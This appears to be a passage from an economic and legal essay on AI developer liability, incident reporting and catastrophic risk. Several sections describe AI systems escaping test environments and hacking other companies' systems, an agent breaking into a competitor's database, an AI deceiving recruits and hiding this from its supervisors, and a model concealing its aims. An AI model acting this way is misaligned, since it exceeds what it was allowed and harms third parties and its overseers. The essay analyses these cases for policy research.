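Even if suppliers wouldn't withdraw, it isn't obvious that they should pay for harm their customers cause. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Hay and Spier study products that injure people other than the buyer, such as a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbour's eye. They conclude that when buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, only buyers should be liable. A buyer who expects to pay for accidents will use the mower carefully and pay extra for a safer one, so the manufacturer has a reason to make it.

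This fails when buyers are judgment-proof, because they then want cheap, dangerous mowers and manufacturers supply them. Hay and Spier propose that the buyer pay as much of the damages as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. The manufacturer adds its expected share to the price and designs a safer product to keep that share down. Buyers are still too careless, but fewer people buy the mower and it is less dangerous.

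The rule can fail badly if buyers differ and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred buyers, 99 value it at $12.99 and do no harm with it. The other one values it at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm, but can't pay for that harm. If only buyers are liable, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. Society gains about $296 per hundred buyers after subtracting the harm.

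If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, it must add $3 to the price of every unit, and at $13 the harmless buyers leave. The manufacturer then sells only to harmful buyers and has to charge $310, which they are willing to pay. Society's gain falls from $296 to one cent, and the harm continues. But if harmful buyers are the first to leave when the price rises, liability for the manufacturer works better than liability for buyers alone.

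An AI developer that can tell dangerous customers from harmless ones by seeing how they use its model could charge the riskiest $310 and the others $10, or refuse to serve the riskiest at all. A developer that releases its model's weights can't do either. Hay and Spier's rule for unpaid damages is therefore more promising for models that developers keep on their own servers.

Their model leaves out the cost of lawsuits, although they say the rule makes sense only if the unpaid harm is large enough to justify that cost. DuPont's expense was almost entirely the cost of lawsuits. If the law made developers pay whatever damages their customers couldn't, it would also need a cheap way to dismiss cases in which the developers owed nothing.

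### Passing the bill along

A developer that becomes liable may simply raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own training before competing for travellers.

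Even when only the agencies pay for accidents, the developer has a reason to make its model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one. But the developer may spend too little on safety, because the agencies keep part of the benefit after bargaining over the price.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, only the developer's fee changes. Suppose an agency expects to pay $10 in damages per thousand conversations, and a new law moves $4 of this to the developer. The developer raises its fee by $4, both companies earn what they did before, and neither has a reason to spend more or less on safety.

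Liability that is new has two opposing effects. The incentive to invest in safety depends on the product

(1 − a − aP − w)(b + bP).

Here 1 is the highest price any traveller would pay, and w is the cost of running the model. The agency's costs that remain however well the companies train the model are a, and the accident costs that more training can reduce are b. The developer's new liability also has a part that training can't reduce, aP, and a part that it can, bP.

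Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so their product is 0.01 before the change. New liability of 0.01 that training can reduce raises the product to 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, and the companies have more reason to invest. If the new liability is instead 0.051, of which training can reduce only 0.001, the product falls to 0.45 × 0.021, or about 0.0095. The business has become less profitable, so there is less to gain from improving it. Liability for harms that developers don't know how to prevent could therefore slightly reduce their spending on safety.

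The result that the developer passes on its liability assumes that the agencies are identical, accident costs are small, the developer charges by the amount of use, and each agency negotiates its fee and its own safety spending together with the developer. It also assumes that nobody goes bankrupt and that there are no catastrophes. A bankrupt start-up would not have paid its share of the damages, so moving that share to the developer adds a new cost for the two companies combined. The result therefore fails when the company using the product is bankrupt, which is the situation that led to the lawsuits against DuPont. It fits a large bank or airline that bargains with a developer much better than it fits a start-up that pays the advertised price.

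Tsoy argues that competition among developers would lower the fee without changing how much anyone spends on safety, as long as switching is difficult enough for developers to keep some profit. If the agencies moved to an open model, total spending on safety would generally fall, because no developer would be paying for training that benefits all the agencies.

Tsoy's agencies know how safe the model is, but real customers may not. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), an expert such as a doctor can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Making the doctor liable gives the doctor the right incentive to check the AI's answers, but gives the developer no reason to improve them. Making the developer liable does the reverse. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only if checking is essential and liability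 leads the doctor to do it.

The best rule may therefore change as models improve. Suppose a check takes $5 of a doctor's time and prevents $1,000 of harm whenever the AI is wrong. The check is worth doing if 2% of answers are wrong, because it prevents $20 of harm on average, but not if 0.4% are wrong, because it then prevents only $4. At that point it makes more sense to hold the developer liable and encourage it to remove the remaining errors. De Chiara and colleagues also show that better technology can do harm if doctors stop checking while checks are still worthwhile.

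Safety regulation can also make a product less safe if it applies to only one of the companies that build it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. In a simple version, each unit of safety earns each company $1, and adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. Now suppose a rule requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must then supply all 0.9. The developer earns $0.90 instead of $0.75, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

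A second rule that made the developer add at least 0.5 would restore the total to 1. The backfiring effect may not be common, since Tsoy doesn't find it in a model that includes competition among the downstream companies and treats the cost of safety differently. Neither result directly concerns lawsuits, but if courts judged deployers by a fixed standard and ignored developers, a developer might also leave the safety work to its customers.

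### Misuse, and behaviour nobody chose

These models assume the companies know roughly what could go wrong. Courts ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and some misuse is foreseeable. For example, a chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs.

Courts have been much less willing to make suppliers pay for crimes committed with their products. Hay and Spier note that courts have traditionally refused to do so when a product worked as designed or its user hurt someone on purpose, and that most lawsuits against gun makers over shootings have failed. They ask where responsibility should end in the case of Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a bomb made of fertilizer and diesel fuel in a rented truck. Victims sued the fertilizer's makers, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, partly because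 the makers could not have foreseen such a use.

AI developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a misuse, since they test their models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and publish some of the results. The dispute is then more likely to be about whether their precautions were reasonable. The fertilizer makers could hardly have screened every farmer's purchase, but a developer can screen every request to a model on its own servers. The traditional protection for suppliers of misused products may therefore only partly apply to developers who run their models this way. It fits better when someone has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, unless the developer should have expected that and kept the weights private.

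A model can also do harm that nobody intended, as when the OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company's database. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation. But an employee has mistakenly connected the test computer to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's system.

This would be an easy case in one respect. The developer was running the model itself, so there was no customer between the developer and the victim, and somebody had made an ordinary mistake with an internet connection. A court could treat that mistake much like a laboratory's failure to close a door. After the OpenAI incident, a developer could hardly say that the general danger was unforeseeable, even if it couldn't have guessed which company the model would enter or how.

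Deciding what the law should do is harder when a working product behaves like this. Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent to collect market data, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get it. The firm didn't ask for a break-in, and the developer had trained the model not to commit one. In older cases, courts could usually find a defect in the product or blame a person who had misused it. Here the harm came from steps that resemble a burglar's decisions, but the agent isn't a legal person and has no money. The victim would have to show that the developer's training or the firm's supervision was careless, which could be difficult if nobody can explain why the agent did it. Some pending bills would settle this by statute.

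The implant study doesn't help much here. DuPont could avoid lawsuits over jaw implants by not selling to their manufacturers. A developer can't avoid a risk like this by leaving one sector, because an agent might break into something whether it is doing market research, accounting or scientific work. The developer would have to limit what its agents can do in every sector or make them more reliable. Liability might then lead to more safety research than it did among polymer suppliers, which had a cheaper way to avoid lawsuits.

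### How to tell whether developers are withdrawing

A series of lawsuits over one use of AI would provide the best evidence. Suppose patients of several bankrupt start-ups sue the developers of the underlying models over wrong diagnoses. Researchers could ask the models the same medical questions before and after the suits, and check whether refusals rise faster than they do for tax or engineering questions. They could also look for new bans on medical use in developers' terms. To measure the effect on innovation, they would have to count new products from the developers' customers.

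If Tsoy's result holds, start-ups in medicine will pay more, or buy more insurance, and keep launching products. If AI follows the implant case, some start-ups will lose access to models even when they offer to pay more, and product launches will fall most among those that can't easily switch models. Companies that already use open models could serve as a comparison, as foreign implant makers did for Galasso and Luo, although a threat to open models would affect them too.

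Developers might also refuse medical questions because their models answer them badly, or because a regulator has objected. It would be easier to tell whether lawsuits were the reason if one state gave developers an early way out of them, like the one in the 1998 Act, and similar states did not. Developers can often tell which state a customer is in, so they could restore medical uses first in the state that changed its law. If they did, and the restored products had error rates no higher than other medical software, the lawsuits had been keeping useful products off the market.

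## Models replaced faster than lawsuits end

An AI developer that stops its model from answering medical questions after a lawsuit can allow them again a few months later with a better model. By contrast, mass litigation over a medical device lasted around seven years, and defendants often put off new versions until the suits ended. AI developers replace their models in a fraction of that time and can alter them while people are using them. A court may therefore rule on a model that nobody uses any more, but the developer has many chances to fix the problem before the ruling.

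### The life of one model

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, encouraged him. Ramakrishnan counts the case among the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models. The table compares the suit's timeline with the model's. Its last row assumes that the case will take as long as the average mass litigation over a medical device.

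| Date | Event | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 0 |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies | 11 |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model | 15 |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues | 15 |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 21 |
| August 2032 | The case ends, if it takes seven years | 99 |

OpenAI replaced its standard model 19 days before the family sued. If it kept replacing models at the same pace and the case lasted as long as a mass litigation, it would do so five more times before the case ended. One family's suit may well finish sooner, especially if the two sides settle, but even a two-year case would end a year and a half after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

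GPT-4o's lifespan was not unusually short. Its predecessor, GPT-4, stayed in ChatGPT for about 25 months, while OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 through its API for less than five months. Retiring a model can also be harder than it looks from these dates. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so many people complained that it soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

### What a late judgment can still do

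Discounting weakens the effect of late damages most for start-ups. If a start-up's investors expect 25% a year, $100 million due in seven years is equivalent to about $21 million today, and the company may not expect to exist by then. But slow courts cause this problem, and device makers face it too. Retiring a model doesn't reduce the damages its developer owes.

A short product life does more to limit how useful a judgment is as guidance for other firms. If a court decides that a hip implant needed a stronger coating, manufacturers can use that ruling for years. But a 2032 ruling on how GPT-4o's safeguards worked in long conversations might describe a design that every developer had already dropped. Rulings about a company's procedures should stay useful longer. For example, a finding that a developer had allowed too little time for safety tests would apply just as well to its newest model.

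Old models are also hard to examine as evidence. The family's experts may want to repeat the conversations on the version that was running at the time, and only the developer can supply it. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. The victim would then depend less on reconstructing how a retired model worked.

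The finding that device makers held back new products during litigation probably doesn't apply to whole AI models, because a developer that waited seven years to release its next model would go out of business. A developer could still hold back a particular feature, such as a companion character or memory of past conversations, during a suit over that feature, much as device makers held back the type of device in dispute.

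### Repairing a model after release

Developers can update AI models very quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it began withdrawing that version three days later. An implant maker can't do anything similar for patients who already have the implant. User complaints seem to have prompted the withdrawal, however, and no court was involved.

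*Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2012) models a firm that can spend money on safety before selling a product and remedy defects afterwards, for example through a recall. Liability affects both decisions, and each decision changes the value of the other.

A numerical example, which is not part of their model, shows why this matters for AI. Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that does $1 million of harm a week. The developer will replace the model after a year and must pay for all the harm. It could spend $3 million on extra tests that would cut the chance of the flaw to 10%. Repairing the flaw after release costs $2 million.

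| If the model has the flaw | Cost to the developer | Expected saving from extra tests | Are the tests worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair before replacement | $52 million | $5.2 million | Yes |
| Repair after 40 weeks | $42 million | $4.2 million | Yes |
| Repair after 4 weeks | $6 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Repair after 4 weeks, but $40 million of extra harm on the first day | $46 million | $4.6 million | Yes |

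When repair is fast, the developer skips the tests. This is sensible in the third row, where the tests would cost more than the harm they prevent, but it would be a serious mistake in the fourth, because an update can't undo a death or take back dangerous instructions the model has already given out.

Liability still matters in the third row because it gives the developer a reason to make the repair, which prevents 48 weeks of harm. If so few victims sued that the developer expected to pay for only 3% of that harm, the repair would cost $2 million and save the developer only $1.44 million. The flaw would then remain until the model was replaced. A fall in testing before release is therefore weak evidence that liability has failed, unless repairs have slowed as well.

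*Smart products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) models a firm that is developing a product such as a self-driving car and decides over time how much to invest in its safety and when to start selling it. In the model, strict liability delays the launch and can also reduce investment in safety, whereas Weil expects that investment to increase.

Rapid replacement could produce a similar result in AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million and prevents $1 million of accident costs for every month that a model is on sale. If the developer launches a year before rivals make the model obsolete, the safeguard saves $12 million and is worth building. If liability delays the launch by five months and the rivals don't slow down, the safeguard would save only $7 million, so the developer would leave it out.

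This reasoning applies only to safeguards that can't be reused in the next model. Much safety work can be reused, since a better method of training or monitoring can serve several generations. A self-driving car may also stay on the road for more than a decade, so its maker can spread the cost of safety over a much longer period than an AI developer can. Dawid and Muehlheusser's result gives good reason to doubt that strict liability always increases safety research, but it comes from a theoretical model, and nobody has shown that AI developers respond in this way.

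### When a repair becomes evidence

A developer may hesitate to fix a model if the fix will help the people suing it. To discourage this, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs in American federal courts from using a later repair to prove that a firm was negligent or that its product was defective. Plaintiffs can still cite the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the firm denies it.

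The rule covers only repairs made after the plaintiff's injury. This limits its value to a company that updates its products every few weeks, because many of its fixes will come before somebody's injury. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw on March 1. Someone injured in February can't use the fix to prove a defect, but someone injured in April, through an app still running the old version, may be able to.

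In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court decided that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk countless new lawsuits, just to keep one improvement from a jury. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI includes strict product liability claims in a California court, so a jury might hear about the company's later changes.

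The device study suggests that the court was too confident, because manufacturers did delay redesigns and people in the industry blamed this legal worry. The court's reasoning fits AI better than it fits devices. A device maker that postpones a redesign loses some sales, whereas an AI developer that postpones a fix leaves every user of the model exposed to the same flaw, and each new injury can bring another suit. AI companies have announced safety changes soon after being sued, which also suggests that the worry doesn't usually stop them. But it may affect how they describe a change. A company can present a repair as a general improvement without saying what was wrong with the old version, so other developers learn nothing from it.

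### Reasonable care when practice keeps changing

Negligence law judges a firm by what was reasonable when it acted, but a firm can follow its industry's usual practice and still be negligent. In 1928 two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices.

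An AI developer could be in the tug owner's position within a year. A test that every leading company relied on in the spring may miss the abilities of a model released in the autumn. The developer then can't safely rely on having followed standard practice, and it can't wait for a court to define the new standard. This uncertainty could push companies to stay ahead of their rivals on safety, but it could also lead them to spend money on whatever will look good to a jury, such as long reports, when better monitoring would prevent more harm.

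Jurors may also judge old decisions by newer knowledge. By 2032 they will be familiar with safeguards that nobody had invented in 2024. A dated record of what the developer knew, which tests it ran and why it went ahead would help them judge fairly. Such a record would help careful companies most, because it would also show whether a company had ignored a warning.

A developer that keeps control of a model after release must take care for longer. American courts have been reluctant to require manufacturers to recall products unless a regulator orders it, although manufacturers may have to warn customers about dangers they discover after the sale. A developer that runs a model on its own servers, by contrast, decides every day whether to keep offering it. If it learns of a flaw in June, a court can ask why the model was still running unchanged in July. European law is moving the same way,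 since the EU's new Product Liability Directive can make a company liable for failing to supply a safety update. A developer that has published its model's weights can only offer a corrected version, which people may not switch to.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

All this assumes that the developer looks for flaws. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits will discourage developers from looking, which he finds especially disturbing because society relies heavily on them to discover the risks of their own models.

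The strength of the effect should depend on what the developer can do about a flaw once it finds one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm, and a $1 million test would reveal it. If the developer doesn't run the test and the harm occurs, there is a 20% chance that a court would hold it liable, because the victims would struggle to prove carelessness. If it finds the flaw and does nothing, the chance rises to 90%. The table shows the developer's expected cost, assuming it takes the cheapest option after a test.

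| | A $5 million repair exists | The only remedy is a $50 million withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Developer doesn't run the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developer doesn't run the test, and courts punish failures to look | $7 million | $7 million |

When the repair is cheap, the developer tests even without a special rule. Ramakrishnan's worry applies to the right-hand column, where the developer saves $4 million by not testing. Society would want the test in both cases because the expected harm is $10 million. Fast updates therefore reduce the problem for flaws that a developer can correct in a few days, but they do little about dangers it doesn't know how to remove, such as a general ability to help with cyberattacks.

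The bottom row assumes that courts hold a developer liable 70% of the time, instead of 20%, when it didn't look for dangers. American law already allows something like this. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products. But the victim must still show what a proper test would have found. That was possible for asbestos, which had been making workers ill for decades. It is much harder for a model that was on sale for 15 months and had abilities nobody had seen before.

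Courts could also reward diligence. If they treated a $9 million partial safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that tested and then installed it would owe nothing. Testing would then cost $1.9 million on average, slightly less than not testing, but victims would bear whatever harm the safeguard failed to prevent.

Strict liability seems to handle this problem better than it handles launch dates. A developer must pay whether or not it was careless, so having no record of the danger doesn't protect it. It would still benefit from having no records if they would be the only proof that its model caused the harm, as they might be after an anonymous cyberattack.

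### Reporting with and without a regulator

Medical device makers had much less freedom to stay ignorant, because they answered to the FDA. So the device studies can't show how much testing those companies would have done if lawsuits had been their only reason to test. AI developers in the United States are closer to that situation.

Federal rules were still limited in autumn 2026, even though OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked another company that July. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the White House's new framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did tell European regulators about the July escape. It also mentions assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for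 such events.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the president's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, but these were voluntary.

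Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often revealed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These delays fit Ramakrishnan's argument but don't prove it. Companies may also have stayed quiet to protect their reputations, or because they took weeks to work out what had happened.

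Outside audits are another answer to his concern, because an auditor can insist on a test that the developer would rather skip. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

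### Protection for companies that report

Governments can also make it less risky to admit mistakes. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine such systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or another body as one of the main design decisions. It also considers near misses, which harm nobody and so rarely lead to a lawsuit.

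New York's RAISE Act gives companies less reassurance. It requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Under the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, that office may pass the reports to other agencies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Developers must therefore expect that a report could lead to an enforcement case.

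In November 2026 the White House task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. It also wanted to shield operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action by regulators. The proposal is narrower than the push on AI liability that some headlines described. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises an account of it by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

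The recommendation mainly concerns victims of AI-driven attacks, such as a bank or power company whose systems an AI agent has entered. It covers action by regulators and would not stop a customer from suing the bank. It also does not give AI developers immunity for harm their models cause. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety, so it seems to want suits against developers. The recommendation therefore does little about the problem Ramakrishnan raises.

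The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an older law, comes closer. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about digital threats under its rules. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap measure keeps this protection in place until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. The law covers information about attacks, which is different from a developer's discovery that its own model gives dangerous medical advice.

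If such protection made AI developers' reports secret, developers might look harder for dangers but have less reason to fear lawsuits from the people they harmed. The injury reports that the FDA kept out of its public database had no effect on lawsuits. A compromise would keep the reports out of court but let victims use the underlying records, such as conversation logs. American law already treats hospitals' confidential safety reports roughly this way, and patients can still use their medical records.

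### Measuring repairs and disclosure

Researchers could measure how quickly developers fix flaws by sending the same few hundred risky requests to each major model every week. After a lawsuit over one kind of answer, they could compare how long developers take to fix that flaw with how long they take to fix similar flaws that nobody has sued over. If lawsuits speed up repairs, developers should fix the flaw in the lawsuit sooner, including at companies that haven't been sued. If developers fear that a repair will become evidence, the defendant should fix it more slowly than its rivals.

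Publicity would complicate the comparison, because a suit that makes the news also alarms customers, as the CT scanner scandal did. Researchers would need to find flaws that attracted similar press coverage but no suit. Comparing states with different laws would help less than usual, since a developer normally updates its model for the whole country at once.

Disclosure is harder to measure, because a developer may report more incidents if it becomes more honest, tests more or builds more dangerous models. A better measure is the share of incidents found by independent researchers that developers had already disclosed. If that share fell from 15 out of 20 one year to 8 out of 20 after a wave of lawsuits, Ramakrishnan's concern would have strong support. The audits due to begin at the end of 2026 allow a further check. If disclosure fell only at developers without outside auditors, lawsuits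 would probably be safe to use alongside audits but risky to rely on alone. However, the six companies that volunteered may have been more open from the start, so researchers would have to compare each company with its own earlier record.

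## Harms larger than any company can pay for

Fast repairs limit damage that builds up week by week, but they can't undo the release of a virus that a model helped someone design. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for only a small part of a disaster like the pandemic.

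The companies in the studies of medical devices could mostly pay what they owed, so those studies show how firms respond to losses they will bear. They provide little evidence about what firms do when harm exceeds what they can pay and further harm costs them nothing. The studies of polluters and oil drillers are more relevant. Those companies took less care when their liability stopped at their assets, and even a rich AI developer is in the same position if the possible harm exceeds its assets.

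### Where a developer stops paying for safety

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without special precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. Under strict liability, it loses all its assets if the disaster happens. The table shows the total cost of each choice, which is the price of the safety measures plus the expected loss.

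| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Expected total cost to the developer | Expected total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer stops at basic safety because advanced safety would cost it $40 million more and reduce its expected losses by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion). Society's expected losses would fall by $1 billion (0.5% of $200 billion).

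By the same arithmetic, strict liability leads a richer developer to choose more safety. It chooses advanced safety once it has more than $8 billion to lose, and comprehensive safety once it has more than $37.5 billion. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, so they would have good reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so under strict liability it chooses the more profitable release.

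A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of that value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a disaster, and victims could claim only what was left. The prospect of losing that value still gives shareholders a reason to be careful, even without lawsuits.

### Why negligence may do better

Negligence has the same advantage here as for the poor firm with the delivery truck. If courts treat advanced safety as reasonable care, the developer with $5 billion pays $50 million for it and owes nothing after a disaster. Stopping at basic safety would cost $60 million on average, so the developer chooses advanced safety. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability they can't make that argument, and decisions may fall to businesspeople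 and programmers who worry less about risk.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give this developer a significant incentive to adopt comprehensive safety, but by his own numbers the incentive seems too weak. The developer can always choose basic safety at an expected cost of $60 million, so it won't spend $200 million on comprehensive safety under any rule that can take only its assets. If courts treated anything less than comprehensive safety as careless, the developer would go back to basic safety. A very demanding standard could therefore lead to a more dangerous model than a moderate standard would.

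The advantage of negligence also depends on whether juries would blame a developer for a disaster even though it took the advanced measures. Those measures are still its cheapest choice only if the chance of being blamed anyway is below 40%. With $200 billion of damage and thousands of victims, a careful developer might not count on the chance being that low. If it expects to be held liable whatever it does, negligence gives it the same incentives as strict liability.

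Neither rule has much effect on a company that already expects to fail. Consider a developer that owns $1 billion and must repay $1.2 billion to its lenders next year. A cautious release would bring in $100 million, which leaves nothing for the shareholders. A hasty release has an even chance of bringing in $1 billion, which would leave them $800 million. But it carries a 5% risk of a $50 billion accident. The shareholders prefer the hasty release because they would otherwise lose everything.

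Liability can also stop deterring harm in the middle of a disaster. Once a model has done $6 billion of damage, a developer with $5 billion can't lose any more money by leaving it running. Only criminal law, regulators and the consciences of its staff then give the developer a reason to switch it off.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages can't deter harms this large. He proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it could still afford to.

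In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court awards them $10 million in total as compensation. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

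Such awards could correct the incentives in Ramakrishnan's example. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe, so a developer with basic safety and a 1% risk of catastrophe has a 50% risk of a near miss. The award for each near miss should be one-fiftieth of $200 billion, or $4 billion, which the developer can pay. Advanced safety cuts the risk of a near miss from 50% to 25%, which saves the developer $1 billion on average, the same amount it saves society.

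The calculation depends on near misses being common. With only ten for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $20 billion, and the developer could pay a quarter of it. Weil acknowledges that ten would probably not be enough for the most extreme risks, whereas with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. A model that hid its aims until it could do serious damage might produce no near misses.

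A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. After the drug trial, for instance, the developer could train its model never to recruit patients. That would prevent another such lawsuit but not remove the model's tendency to deceive. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

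American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and no precedent exists for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts can change the rules on malice and recklessness, but he considers legislation more likely. The award would also be a huge windfall for people who each lost $100,000. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

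The hardest problem may be estimating the risk. If the true risk in the drug trial was 0.02%, the right award is $200 million instead of $2 billion, and experts might never agree on which figure is correct. Weil fairly replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before release, when they know less. But a regulator often needs less precision than a jury, which has to name a sum. For example, a regulator can require a $1 million precaution that is clearly worthwhile at either level of risk.

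### Safety research that only prevents catastrophes

Chen and Hua study a similar idea with a formal model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024; final version in *The Economic Journal*, 2026). Their earlier work compared safety spending before a sale with repairs afterwards. The new model covers AI products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk that makes full liability impractical.

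Chen and Hua find that making a firm pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can stop it from giving its product too much autonomy. Society can gain from this even if the firm then does less research. Well-designed liability can also lead to the right amount of research if the research is "balanced" and reduces AI's general risk, but not if it is aimed only at the extreme risk. In that case, regulation can do better.

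An example, not theirs, shows why. Suppose each trip by a delivery robot causes an average of $10 of ordinary harm and $4 of expected catastrophic harm that its maker will never pay for. A court can make up the difference by charging the maker 1.4 times the harm in every ordinary accident, or an average of $14 per trip. If research then halves both kinds of harm, the charge falls to $7, which is also the new total harm. But if research removes only the catastrophic risk, the charge stays at $14, so the research saves the maker nothing in liability.

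Weil's version would avoid this problem if juries could tell that the extreme risk had fallen, because they would then award less. But that reduction is hard to measure. A better way to detect a model that is plotting against its users might prevent a catastrophe without changing the number of ordinary accidents, so a jury would have to rely on an expert's opinion of its value. The case for regulation is therefore strongest for this kind of safety research. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it on AI companies.

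### Can releasing a model be negligent?

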